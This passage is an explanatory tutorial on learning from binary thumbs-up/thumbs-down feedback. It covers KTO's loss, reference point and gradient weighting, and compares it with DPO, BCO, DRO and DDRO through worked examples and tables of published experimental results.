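This definition would solve the problem of the partition function. At the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, a response's log-ratio is r(x,y)/β − log Z(x). The KL divergence averages the same expression over the policy's responses, so it contains the same −log Z(x), and subtracting it leaves only the response's reward minus the average reward, divided by β. In the earlier example with two responses and β = 0.5, the log-ratios at the optimum are −0.82 for A and 1.18 for B, and the KL divergence is 0.47. Subtracting 0.47 and multiplying by β gives −0.65 and 0.35. These are exactly the true rewards,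 0 and 1, minus the policy's average reward of 0.65. (KTO's own loss has a different optimum, however.)

Computing the exact z₀ would mean sampling many responses to every prompt at every step, which is slow. KTO instead reuses the batch. It matches each of the batch's m prompts with a response that belongs to another prompt, such as the next one in the batch, and averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs:

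$$\hat z_0 = \max(0,\, \bar\rho), \qquad \bar\rho = \frac{\rho_\theta(x_1,y_2) + \rho_\theta(x_2,y_3) + \dots + \rho_\theta(x_m,y_1)}{m}$$

The clamp is there because an average of a few log-ratios can be negative, even though a KL divergence can't. Every example in the batch uses the same estimate, and no gradient flows through it.

Ethayarajh and colleagues call this estimate biased and defend the bias on the grounds that people give too much weight to examples they have seen recently, even irrelevant ones. It is a crude estimate of the KL divergence because the policy would hardly ever write the mismatched responses, and a single number per batch can't capture a Z(x) that differs from prompt to prompt.

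The reference point rises when training makes a kind of text more likely regardless of the prompt. Suppose the good examples all open with the same friendly phrase, and the policy learns to open every response with it. The log-ratios rise for both the good examples and the mismatched pairs, so the reference point rises too and the loss barely improves. To lower the loss substantially, the policy has to make a good response more likely after its own prompt than after another example's prompt.

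### A batch of four

The table shows four examples from the middle of training, with β = 0.1 and both weights set to 1. To estimate z₀, KTO pairs the beach post with the recipe answer (log-ratio 1), the recipe question with the travel answer (3), the travel question with the coding answer (−2), and the coding question with the beach summary (6). These log-ratios average 2, so ẑ₀ = 2. The last column shows σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), each example's weight in the gradient.

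| Example | Label | Log-ratio | u | Loss | Weight and direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach summary | Good | 12 | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.20, up |
| Recipe answer | Good | −38 | −4.0 | 0.98 | 0.02, up |
| Travel answer | Bad | 7 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.24, down |
| Coding answer | Bad | −18 | −2.0 | 0.12 | 0.10, down |

The recipe answer has by far the highest loss, because it is labelled "good" and the policy has become much less likely to write it. It also has the smallest weight, about one-eleventh of the weight on the beach summary, which the policy already favours.

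### Why KTO ignores examples it gets very wrong

The weight follows from differentiating the loss. Within u, only log π_θ(y|x) depends on the parameters in training, since the reference policy is frozen and z₀ counts as a constant. The slope of the logistic function is σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), so the gradient for one example is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{KTO}} = \mp\,\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

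with a minus sign for good responses and a plus sign for bad ones. In DPO, the corresponding weight is 1 − σ(u), where u is the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and the rejected response.

| u | KTO weight (good response) | DPO weight (pair) |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Both methods reduce the weight on examples that the policy already gets right, but they differ on the ones it gets wrong. As u falls from 0 to −4, DPO's weight nearly doubles, while KTO's falls to 7% of its starting value. The hinge loss from the previous section is closer to DPO here, since it gives the same weight to every pair below the margin. For a bad response, KTO's weight is small at u = +4, where the policy gives the response far too much probability.

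KTO still trains on responses that have a low probability under the initial model. When training begins, the policy equals the reference policy, so all log-ratios are zero and every example has the maximum weight of 0.25. An example reaches u = −4 only if training on the rest of the data moves its log-ratio far in the wrong direction, by about 40 when β is 0.1.

Whether this helps depends on why the example conflicts with the others, because the loss can't distinguish a mistake from an important exception. Suppose someone hits thumbs-up by accident on a useless reply. Hundreds of other labels make such replies less likely, u falls, and the accidental label soon has little effect, whereas DPO would keep pushing the model to fit it. But if most users like short answers and a few prompts need long ones, the thumbs-up labels on those long answers also conflict with the majority, and KTO may stop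 learning from them too.

Ethayarajh and colleagues accept that KTO can underfit for this reason, and suggest a lower β and more epochs (passes through the data). Lowering β to 0.01 would change the recipe answer's u from −4 to −0.4 and raise its weight back to 0.24. They recommend DPO when preferences are clean and consistent, and KTO when preferences are noisy or contradict each other. They also prove a theorem that favours KTO in the second case.

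Prospect theory does little to explain why KTO stops responding to large losses, because in that theory people become only slightly less sensitive as losses grow. On Tversky and Kahneman's median curve, the slope 40 units from the reference point is 64% of the slope at 1 unit, compared with 7% on KTO's curve with β = 0.1.

### Weights, batch size and learning rate

Real feedback rarely contains equal numbers of good and bad examples. With n_D good examples and n_U bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

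$$1 \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \;\le\; \frac{4}{3}$$

and leaving one of the weights at 1. If there are ten bad examples for every good one, λ_U stays at 1 and λ_D goes to between 10 and 13.3. They found the range by experiment. On a mixture of three human-labelled datasets, the 4:3 end worked best whichever class was rarer, and on UltraFeedback 1:1 did. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, they suggest tilting the balance towards the bad examples instead. This would also suit data in which the "good" response was merely the less toxic of two.

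At the extreme, the data contain only good or only bad examples. Trained on good examples alone, KTO averaged 31.1 over six benchmarks, similar to SFT's 29.7. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for KTO in the TRL library, mentions that some users have trained successfully on bad examples alone, and advises a cautious learning rate in that case.

KTO's reference point, z₀, makes training sensitive to how a batch is split into steps and across devices. Hugging Face recommends at least four examples per step on each device and 16 to 128 in total, and warns that small steps give a poor estimate of z₀ even when the total is large. Its library also includes a loss that doesn't use this estimate, for cases where the good responses are better than what the model would write by default.

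KTO starts with half of DPO's gradient weight, which is a reason to use a higher learning rate, but the original experiments used the same rate for both. Hugging Face recommends a rate between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, with a maximum of about 10⁻⁶ for most models at β = 0.1. The maximum is lower at smaller β, so anyone who lowers β to avoid underfitting should also lower the learning rate, and the extra epochs then have to make up for the smaller steps.

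### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues also used prospect theory to explain why some existing methods work. They call a loss human-aware (a HALO) if it has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[a_{x,y}\; v\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim Q}[\hat r_\theta(x,y')]\big)\Big] + C$$

Here a is +1 or −1, C depends only on the data, and r̂_θ is the log-ratio times a normalising factor such as β. The value function v must be non-decreasing, and concave for gains. Responses drawn from the distribution Q set the reference point.

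In KTO, Q is the policy itself. DPO fits the definition if Q puts all its weight on the rejected response and v is log σ. PPO's clipped objective also fits. The original SLiC-HF does not fit because it has no reference policy. Conditional SFT, which tags each response "good" or "bad" during training and adds the "good" tag to the prompt at inference, does not fit either.

To test whether the distinction matters, they used each of four methods to train seven models: Pythia at 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, and Llama at 7, 13 and 30 billion. The training data combined Anthropic-HH, OpenAssistant and SHP, a set of preferences derived from Reddit votes. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the target texts from supervised fine-tuning, many of them human-written.

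DPO and an offline version of PPO represented the human-aware losses. Instead of using a reward model, this version of PPO gave every preferred response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1. The researchers also kept the old policy in PPO's probability ratios fixed, and clipped the ratios only outside the range 0.25 to 4, which is much wider than usual.

DPO and offline PPO matched or beat SLiC and conditional SFT at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. Only the two larger Llama models trained with DPO or offline PPO won at least half of their comparisons. None of the methods improved much on SFT in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

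This is weak evidence that being human-aware is what helps. Each side had only two methods, and the sides also differed in whether the loss contained a reference policy. The definition is also loose enough that a small change to SLiC moves it from one group to the other. The normalised hinge from the previous section satisfies the definition because −max(0, 1 − z) never decreases and is concave.

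Offline PPO performed about as well as DPO on every model except Llama-30B, even though its rewards recorded only whether a response was good or bad and its loss never compared the two responses in a pair. But it did much worse on Llama-30B and was sensitive to its settings, so Ethayarajh and colleagues set out to design a more reliable loss for the same good-or-bad signal.

### How KTO performed against DPO

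KTO's first test used the same seven models, data and judge. After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. When the researchers skipped SFT and trained the pretrained models directly, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models. The difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters, while the Pythia models showed no significant difference. Without SFT, the DPO models wrote much longer responses, rambling and inventing whole conversations, while the KTO models' responses stayed about the same length. Llama-13B and Llama-30B did about as well with KTO alone as with SFT followed by KTO.

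The largest gain came with a different model and dataset, when the researchers trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, for one epoch on UltraFeedback. The benchmarks cover school mathematics (GSM8K), varied reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH), general knowledge (MMLU), programming (HumanEval) and questions in many languages (TydiQA). AlpacaEval 2 gives a win rate.

| Training | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU | HumanEval | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
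|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 30.1 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 30.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 30.7 | 37.7 | 11.6 |

KTO led by 13.5 points on GSM8K even though both methods learned from the same responses and KTO discarded the pairing. KTO still led when it trained on only one response from each pair, and so on half as much data. But MMLU and HumanEval barely changed, and KTO lost five points on TydiQA. Each number is a single score without an error bar, from answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7. GSM8K also counts only exact matches, so some of the gain may reflect how the model formats its final answer.

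On OpenAssistant, the researchers trained Mistral-7B, another open model, and again compared its responses with the SFT targets. As judged by GPT-4, the DPO model won 60.0% of comparisons and the KTO model won 65.2%, each with a margin of error of about 3.7 points. KTO still won 63.1% when trained on only one response per prompt, which is far less data. The official instruction-tuned Mistral won 62.1%, and the untuned model won 52.5%.

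Human raters saw a larger gap between KTO and DPO than GPT-4 did. In 214 comparisons for each method, they preferred KTO's response to the target 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1%, a significant difference. Ethayarajh and colleagues connect this with a theorem that two reward functions can imply the same preferences but different human values, so fitting preferences may not maximise what people get out of a response. A simpler possible explanation is that GPT-4 is a noisy judge, since it agreed with individual human verdicts only 66% to 69% of the time.

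To test KTO on unbalanced data, Llama-7B was trained on progressively fewer good examples. With 90% of the good examples removed and λ_D set to 13.33, KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the full set of pairs. This shows that KTO doesn't need a matching good response for each bad one. It is weak evidence of KTO's quality, however, because preference tuning had improved models of this size so little.

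### Which parts of the loss matter

The researchers then changed one part of KTO at a time and repeated the UltraFeedback run.

| Variant | GSM8K | BBH | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
| Reference point fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 |
| −log σ in place of 1 − σ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 |
| Straight line in place of the logistic curve | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 |
| No reference policy (λ_D = 1.75) | 47.5 | 51.6 | 9.7 |
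| *DPO, for comparison* | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 |

In the third row, replacing 1 − σ with −log σ gives KTO the same gradient weight as DPO, so examples that the policy gets very wrong keep nearly full weight. The scores fall almost exactly to DPO's level. In this experiment, most of KTO's advantage seems to have come from giving such examples little weight, and little of it from the binary labels or the reference point. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's scores, which are noisy enough to make this explanation plausible.

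Fixing the reference point at zero lowered scores by about four points on each reasoning benchmark and hardly at all on AlpacaEval 2. So the estimate of z₀ is useful, but KTO mostly works without it. With a linear value function, the push on each example never weakens, however far its log-ratio has moved, and performance on BBH collapsed.

Running KTO without a reference policy saves the memory needed to hold a second model. This version still beat DPO on GSM8K, BBH and AlpacaEval 2, but it needed careful tuning, because setting λ_D to 1.5 or 2 instead of 1.75 lowered its scores on the reasoning benchmarks by several points.

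Loss aversion did not help. The tested setting closest to Tversky and Kahneman's loss-aversion value of 2.25 counted bad examples twice as much as good ones (λ_U = 1, λ_D = 0.5). It lowered GSM8K to 47.0 and BBH to 30.5, well below SFT's 46.3 on BBH. Counting good examples twice as much instead (λ_D = 2) gave 43.0 on GSM8K and 45.3 on BBH. Changing β affected BBH less than GSM8K, where 0.01 gave 54.0 and 0.5 gave 45.0.

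### Humanline: KTO with a moving reference policy

KTO leaves out the part of prospect theory that describes how people misjudge probabilities. People overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes and underestimate the chance of typical ones. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), which shares two authors with KTO, argues that samples from the current policy are closer to the distribution people perceive than a fixed dataset is, and that this helps explain why online training usually beats offline training. If so, offline training might get the same benefit from a loss that imitates this distortion.

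Their recipe makes two changes, which apply to KTO, DPO and GRPO (a simplified relative of PPO). Every k steps, it replaces the reference policy with the policy from one step earlier. It also clips each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before computing the loss. They tested the recipe on Llama3-8B-Instruct, using UltraFeedback prompts and a reward model's scores, and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The length-controlled figures correct for the judge's preference for long answers.

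| Training | KTO, length-controlled | KTO, raw | DPO, length-controlled | DPO, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 17.4% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 16.1% |
| Offline, humanline | 22.2% | 14.7% | 24.8% | 20.2% |
| Online | 22.5% | 19.5% | 25.0% | 23.0% |
| Online, humanline | 22.8% | 18.8% | 26.8% | 23.6% |

The humanline version of offline KTO matched online KTO on length-controlled win rate. Its raw win rate hardly improved, partly because its answers were about a fifth shorter than the online model's. When the training responses came from a different model, Gemma2-9B, however, the raw win rate rose from 15.3% to 20.3%. The choice of offline data still matters a great deal. In a test with DPO, training on the quarter of the data with the lowest probability under the initial model gave clearly worse results than training on the rest.

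DPO scored higher than KTO in every row and on both measures, by margins from under one point to about five and a half. This reverses the result of the 2024 experiments, which involved some of the same researchers. A reward model labelled these pairs, so the labels can't contradict each other the way those from many annotators can. This may be the kind of clean data for which the researchers had earlier recommended DPO.

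One version of online KTO samples eight responses to each prompt, then labels the best one good and the worst one bad. This worked better than labelling each response by whether its score passed a threshold. This result suggests that KTO can benefit from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, even though its loss doesn't use them.

Nobody measured how people perceive the probabilities of a model's responses. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh assumed that the curve for monetary gambles also applies here, and they list this as a limitation. Updating the reference policy produced most of the improvement, and it may have helped simply because it lets the policy move further from its starting point, since the log-ratios then measure only the most recent steps.

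### KTO for code and diffusion models

Code is a natural source of binary feedback because a computer can run a program and check the result. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on the standard KTO loss, which uses a label and reference point for the whole output, and adds feedback on individual functions.

KTO needs a larger change to work with diffusion language models. These models start with a fully masked response and fill in its tokens over several rounds, many at a time, rather than writing from left to right. The probability of the finished response is therefore not a simple product of token probabilities, and nobody can compute its log-ratio exactly.

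Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, replace the log-probability with an estimate of its evidence lower bound (ELBO). They mask random tokens in the response, score how well the model predicts them, and average the scores over four or eight random masks. They then use the difference between the policy's estimate and the reference policy's in place of the log-ratio. Using the same masks for both models cancels some of the noise.

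Their method, ELBO-KTO, also has a simpler reference point. Estimating z₀ from mismatched pairs would require many more noisy ELBO estimates, so they use the average over the batch's own examples, which requires no extra estimates. In the batch of four above, this average would be −9.25, compared with KTO's 2. The average can be negative, and it depends on the mix of good and bad examples in the batch.

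LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, was trained on two datasets. On test prompts, a GPT-4o-mini judge preferred the trained model to the original 65.9% of the time on the smaller dataset, kto-mix-14k, and 62.3% on UltraFeedback, counting ties as half a win. With a second judge, the figures were 63.8% and 62.2%. GSM8K accuracy rose from 79.5% to 82.8% after training on UltraFeedback, and scores on most other benchmarks changed by less than a point.

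The reference point had a larger effect here than in the original ablation. Across three combinations of β and learning rate, using the batch average instead of no baseline added 5 to 9 points to the win rate. Removing good examples also hurt performance much more than removing bad ones, even after Jindal and colleagues reweighted the two classes to contribute equally. This is a practical concern for anyone collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings if most of the users who give them are complaining.

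## Other ways to learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down

KTO has no second response to subtract, so it compares each response's log-ratio with an average over the batch. Other methods for binary feedback handle this differently. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) trains the policy as a classifier with one threshold for all prompts. Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) trains a second network to estimate the prompt-dependent term that would cancel if there were a second response to the same prompt. Density-ratio methods compare the good responses as a group with the bad responses as a group.

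### BCO: classification

A spam filter computes a score for each email, and the logistic function turns that score (the logit) into a probability that the email is spam. BCO trains a language model in the same way. The logit is the implicit reward r̂_θ, which is β times the log-ratio, and the two classes are good and bad responses. The usual loss for such a classifier is binary cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y))\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[\log\sigma(-\hat r_\theta(x,y))\big]$$

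Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, connect this loss to DPO. Take a good response with implicit reward a and a bad response to the same prompt with implicit reward b. Then

$$\underbrace{\log\big(1+e^{\,b-a}\big)}_{\text{DPO loss}} \;<\; \log\big(1+e^{-a}+e^{\,b}+e^{\,b-a}\big) \;=\; \underbrace{\log\big(1+e^{-a}\big)+\log\big(1+e^{\,b}\big)}_{\text{cross-entropy}}$$

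The inequality holds because e^(−a) and e^b are both positive. The cross-entropy splits into one term for a and one for b, so training can compute each term from a single response. Any policy with a low cross-entropy must also have a low DPO loss.

Jung and colleagues conclude that training the classifier implicitly minimises the DPO loss, but the inequality doesn't prove this, because an upper bound can reach its minimum at a different policy from the DPO loss. If people prefer summary A to summary B in 73% of comparisons, DPO's implicit rewards for the two end up 1 apart with unlimited data, because σ(1) = 0.73. If each comparison is instead split into a "good" label for the winner and a "bad" label for the loser, A is good 73% of the time and B 27% of the time. The classifier's best logits are then 1 and −1, which are 2 apart. In this example, the classifier moves the policy as far as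 DPO would with half the β.

The bound is also loose when the implicit rewards are not centred on zero. If a = −1 and b = −3, the policy separates the two responses well and the DPO loss is only 0.13, but the cross-entropy is 1.36 because the good response has a negative score. BCO therefore subtracts a shift δ from every implicit reward. The difference a − b stays the same, so the inequality still holds, and the extra terms are smallest when δ is halfway between a and b. With δ = −2, the cross-entropy drops to 0.63.

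Single responses have no partner from which to compute that midpoint. BCO uses the midpoint between the average implicit reward of all good examples and that of all bad ones, and tracks it with a moving average:

$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big]\Big)$$

This shift serves the same purpose as KTO's reference point, but it comes from real prompt-response pairs instead of mismatched ones, and it can be negative. Like KTO's estimate, it is one number for all prompts.

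Unlike KTO, BCO keeps almost full weight on examples that the policy gets very wrong. When Ethayarajh and colleagues changed KTO to do the same in an ablation, its scores fell to about DPO's level.

To test the shift, Jung and colleagues split the pairs in Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback into separate responses with binary labels and trained two models, StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B. GPT-4 judged the results. On Anthropic-HH, KTO improved the win rate over the SFT model by only about half as much as DPO did. The plain classifier also fell short of DPO. Adding the shift substantially improved the classifier with both models on both datasets, and the shifted version beat DPO in two of the four cases (StableLM on Anthropic-HH and Mistral on UltraFeedback).

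KTO's weak result on Anthropic-HH conflicts with the original KTO experiments, where it was competitive with DPO on a mixture that included the same dataset. Jung and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for every method. KTO starts with half the gradient weight of DPO or the classifier, so it may have done worse partly because it took smaller steps.

### When good and bad labels come from different prompts

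The link between BCO and DPO assumes that the good and bad responses answer the same set of prompts. Real feedback often violates this assumption. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most of its thumbs-up will be on writing prompts and most of its thumbs-down on coding prompts. A loss that separates good examples from bad ones can then fall partly because the policy treats the two topics differently. On coding prompts, most updates make a response less likely, and few indicate what the model should write instead.

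BCO corrects for this by reweighting the bad examples. Each one counts in proportion to how common its prompt is among the good examples, relative to the bad ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_\theta-\delta)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[w(x)\,\log\sigma(-(\hat r_\theta-\delta))\big], \qquad w(x) = \frac{P(\text{good}\mid x)}{P(\text{bad}\mid x)}$$

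Suppose users rate 100 writing responses and 100 coding responses, and approve of 80 of the writing responses and 20 of the coding responses. Each complaint about writing gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each complaint about coding gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The 20 writing complaints then count as 80 and the 80 coding complaints as 20, which matches the mix of topics among the approved responses.

Nobody knows w(x) exactly, so Jung and colleagues estimate it by predicting from the prompt alone whether the label will be good or bad. Their predictor takes little compute. A 137-million-parameter model turns each prompt into a vector, and eight logistic regressions, each trained on a different split of the data, predict the label from that vector.

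They tested the correction by varying how much of the data came from prompts with both a good and a bad response. The remaining good examples all came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and the remaining bad ones from FLAN, a collection of language tasks such as translation and classification. When only a quarter of the data came from such paired prompts, training on the bad FLAN examples made the KTO and unweighted BCO models worse on FLAN prompts than the SFT model they started from. The reweighted BCO model still did better than the SFT model.

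A more realistic test used UltraFeedback responses from one model at a time, counting a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses to chat prompts received a balanced mix of labels, while its responses to FLAN and question-answering prompts received mostly thumbs-down. Reweighting improved both base models on all three datasets tested, but KTO failed to improve one of the models, StableLM, on two of them.

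The next table shows how often StableLM's answers beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's after training on the GPT-3.5 dataset.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 12.2% |
| With the shift | 13.8% |
| With reweighting | 14.8% |
| With both (BCO) | 16.2% |
| With both, but one logistic regression instead of eight | 14.6% |

Each step in this table is only a point or two, with no error bars, so the FLAN result is better evidence for the reweighting. In a conference version, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) report consistent results across four base models.

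In the writing and coding example, reweighting makes a complaint about coding count for a sixteenth as much as a complaint about writing, even though the model most needs to improve at coding. Jung and colleagues also tried the reverse, reweighting the good examples to match the prompts of the bad ones. This gave the best result of all on one dataset, but on the GPT-3.5 data it did worse than no reweighting.

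### DRO: regression with a value for each prompt

BCO and KTO both replace the prompt-dependent term β log Z(x) with one number shared by many prompts. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, train a network to predict it. They start from the formula behind DPO, in which the reward is the implicit reward plus β log Z(x), and write V(x) for the second term. (Their paper writes τ for β.) The reward r(x,y) comes from the data and can be a rating or simply 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. DRO adjusts the policy and V together to bring the implicit reward plus V(x) as close as possible to this reward:

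$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}}(\pi,V) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{2}\right]$$

In the earlier example with two responses, A and B, DRO should find V(x) = 0.41.

Richemond and colleagues prove that the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, π\*, is the only policy that minimises this loss. A squared error can't be negative, and the error is zero when π = π\* and V = β log Z, so this pair is a minimum. Now suppose some other pair also has zero error. Its policy must satisfy

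$$e^{V(x)/\beta}\,\pi(y\mid x) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

for every response in the data. The probabilities have to sum to one, and only one value of V(x) makes them do so, namely β log Z(x). The other pair is therefore the same as the first.

The last step sums over all responses, so it works only if the data can contain every response that the reference policy can produce, and no others. If some are missing, the equation doesn't constrain their probabilities. The trained model could then fit the observed responses perfectly with a different V(x) and distribute the remaining probability among the missing ones in any way.

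Thumbs-up and thumbs-down logs fall far short of this condition because most prompts have only one response. If V could take any value on each prompt, it could equal that response's reward. The error would then be zero with the policy still equal to the reference policy, and the model would learn nothing. DRO can work on such data only if V generalises, so that its prediction for one prompt reflects the rewards of responses to similar prompts.

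An inaccurate V distorts the policy. Let μ be the distribution that the responses in the data came from. For a fixed V, Richemond and colleagues show that the best policy π_V satisfies

$$\left|\log\frac{\pi_V(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right| \;\le\; \frac{2}{\beta}\,\max_{y}\left|\big(V^{\pi_V}(x)-V(x)\big)\left(1-\frac{\pi_V(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right)\right|$$

Here V^π is the best-fitting value for a given policy π. The bound is zero if V is right, or if the policy produces the same responses as the source of the data. Otherwise it grows with the error in V, and a small β makes it larger. Training changes the policy too little if V is too low and too much if V is too high. In the two-response example, with data drawn from the reference policy, the correct V of 0.41 leads the policy to choose B 65% of the time. Fixing V at 0 lowers this to about 45%, and fixing it at 1 raises it to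 about 89%.

This makes V different from the baselines that reinforcement learning algorithms commonly subtract from the reward only to reduce noise. Those baselines cancel out on average when the responses come from the current policy. In DRO, the responses come from a fixed dataset, so V doesn't cancel out and an error in it changes the result.

Richemond and colleagues compared DRO-V, the practical version of DRO, with KTO on UltraFeedback. They trained T5 models of two sizes and used PaLM 2 to judge the responses.

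| Model | DRO-V against SFT | KTO against SFT | DRO-V against KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large (770 million parameters) | 78.9% | 67.5% | 63.4% |
| T5-XL (3 billion parameters) | 81.5% | 78.2% | 57.5% |

DRO-V beat KTO at both model sizes, but the two methods were not compared on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. DRO-V trained on UltraFeedback's numerical scores, while KTO had less information because it received only a binary label for whether each score was above the batch average. UltraFeedback also has four responses per prompt, which makes V far easier to learn than it would be from a log of single responses. DRO-V's lead was smaller with the larger model.

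The tuning somewhat favored KTO. Richemond and colleagues tried three values of β for KTO and kept the best, 5.0, while DRO-V used a default of 1.0. KTO's win rate at 5.0 was below 70.5%, DRO-V's lowest over the same three values. But 5.0 was the largest value they tried, and KTO might have improved further with a larger one.

One ablation, using shorter runs with T5-Large, tested whether a shared number is good enough. Restricting V to a single value per batch lowered DRO-V's win rate against SFT from 76.6% to 72.1%, so DRO-V kept most of its performance without the finer values. Using one network for both the policy and V lowered the win rate much more, to between 55% and 58%, so DRO-V needs a second network and the memory to train it.

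Richemond and colleagues also describe a version without V. If a prompt has two responses, subtracting one error from the other removes V(x), just as the partition function cancels in DPO. Replacing the difference in reward with a preference label then gives the IPO loss. With only one response per prompt, they use the variance of the errors across the batch, which again treats V as the same for every prompt.

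### DDRO: matching the distribution of good responses

BCO and DRO both aim at a policy defined by rewards. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) introduced DDRO, which instead aims to make the model's responses follow the same distribution as the responses that people label good. We write p⁺ for this distribution and p⁻ for the distribution of bad responses.

The method assumes that the labelled responses came from the reference policy and that people approve of the same share t of them on every prompt. The reference policy is then a mixture:

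$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) = t\,p^+(y\mid x) + (1-t)\,p^-(y\mid x)$$

By Bayes' rule, p⁺ is the reference policy with each response reweighted by its chance of getting a thumbs-up. Suppose the reference policy writes summary A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and readers approve of A 25% of the time and B 75% of the time. Readers then approve of 35% of all summaries, and B makes up 0.15/0.35, or 43%, of those approved. A policy that matches p⁺ would still write A more often than B, even though readers approve of B at three times the rate. There is no β to control how far the policy moves, because the approval rates fix the target.

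Higuchi and Suzuki call DDRO statistically consistent, meaning that the learned policy converges to p⁺ as the number of labels grows. This holds however people form their preferences, whereas DPO converges to the right policy only if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, which cyclic preferences do not. But p⁺ is a modest target. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the good responses alone also converges to it, since maximising the likelihood of samples from a distribution recovers that distribution. DDRO also learns from the bad responses, so it might need less data.

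DDRO works by estimating the ratio p⁻/p⁺, which is how much more typical a response is of the bad set than of the good set. Under the mixture assumption, the policy itself implies an estimate of this ratio:

$$g_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{1-t}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)} - \frac{t}{1-t}$$

If π_θ equals p⁺, then g_θ equals the true ratio. Higuchi and Suzuki fit it with a Bregman divergence, a general measure of the distance between a true ratio and an estimate. Their choice of divergence gives a classification loss:

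$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\log(1+g_\theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[\log(1+1/g_\theta)\big]$$

*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) uses the same technique to build a family of pairwise losses that includes DPO.

The formula is easier to read when t is one half. Let R be π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. The loss for a good response is then log 2 − log R, which is the supervised fine-tuning loss plus a constant. The loss for a bad response is −log(1 − R/2). Its gradient weight is 1 at the start of training, when R is 1. The weight rises to 9 at R = 1.8 and grows without limit as R approaches 2.

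An R of 2 corresponds to a log-ratio of only 0.69 for the whole response, while the log-ratios in the worked KTO batch ran as high as 12. Higuchi and Suzuki saw sudden spikes in the gradient during training. To suppress them, they passed each example's loss through an extra function, log σ, which flattens out at high values. This removes most of the influence of examples with a high loss, somewhat as in KTO.

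They then trained Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and LLaMA-7B on the GPT-3.5 portion of UltraFeedback, converted to binary labels based on helpfulness. The table gives the results for LLaMA-7B. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. For the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates, Llama-3-70B judged the responses.

| Method | BBH | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval |
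|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 32.1 | 5.9 | 28.8 | 17.0 | 66.4 |
| BCO | 33.5 | 8.2 | 31.2 | 21.7 | 51.1 |
| DDRO | 33.3 | 9.9 | 31.8 | 21.9 | 52.8 |

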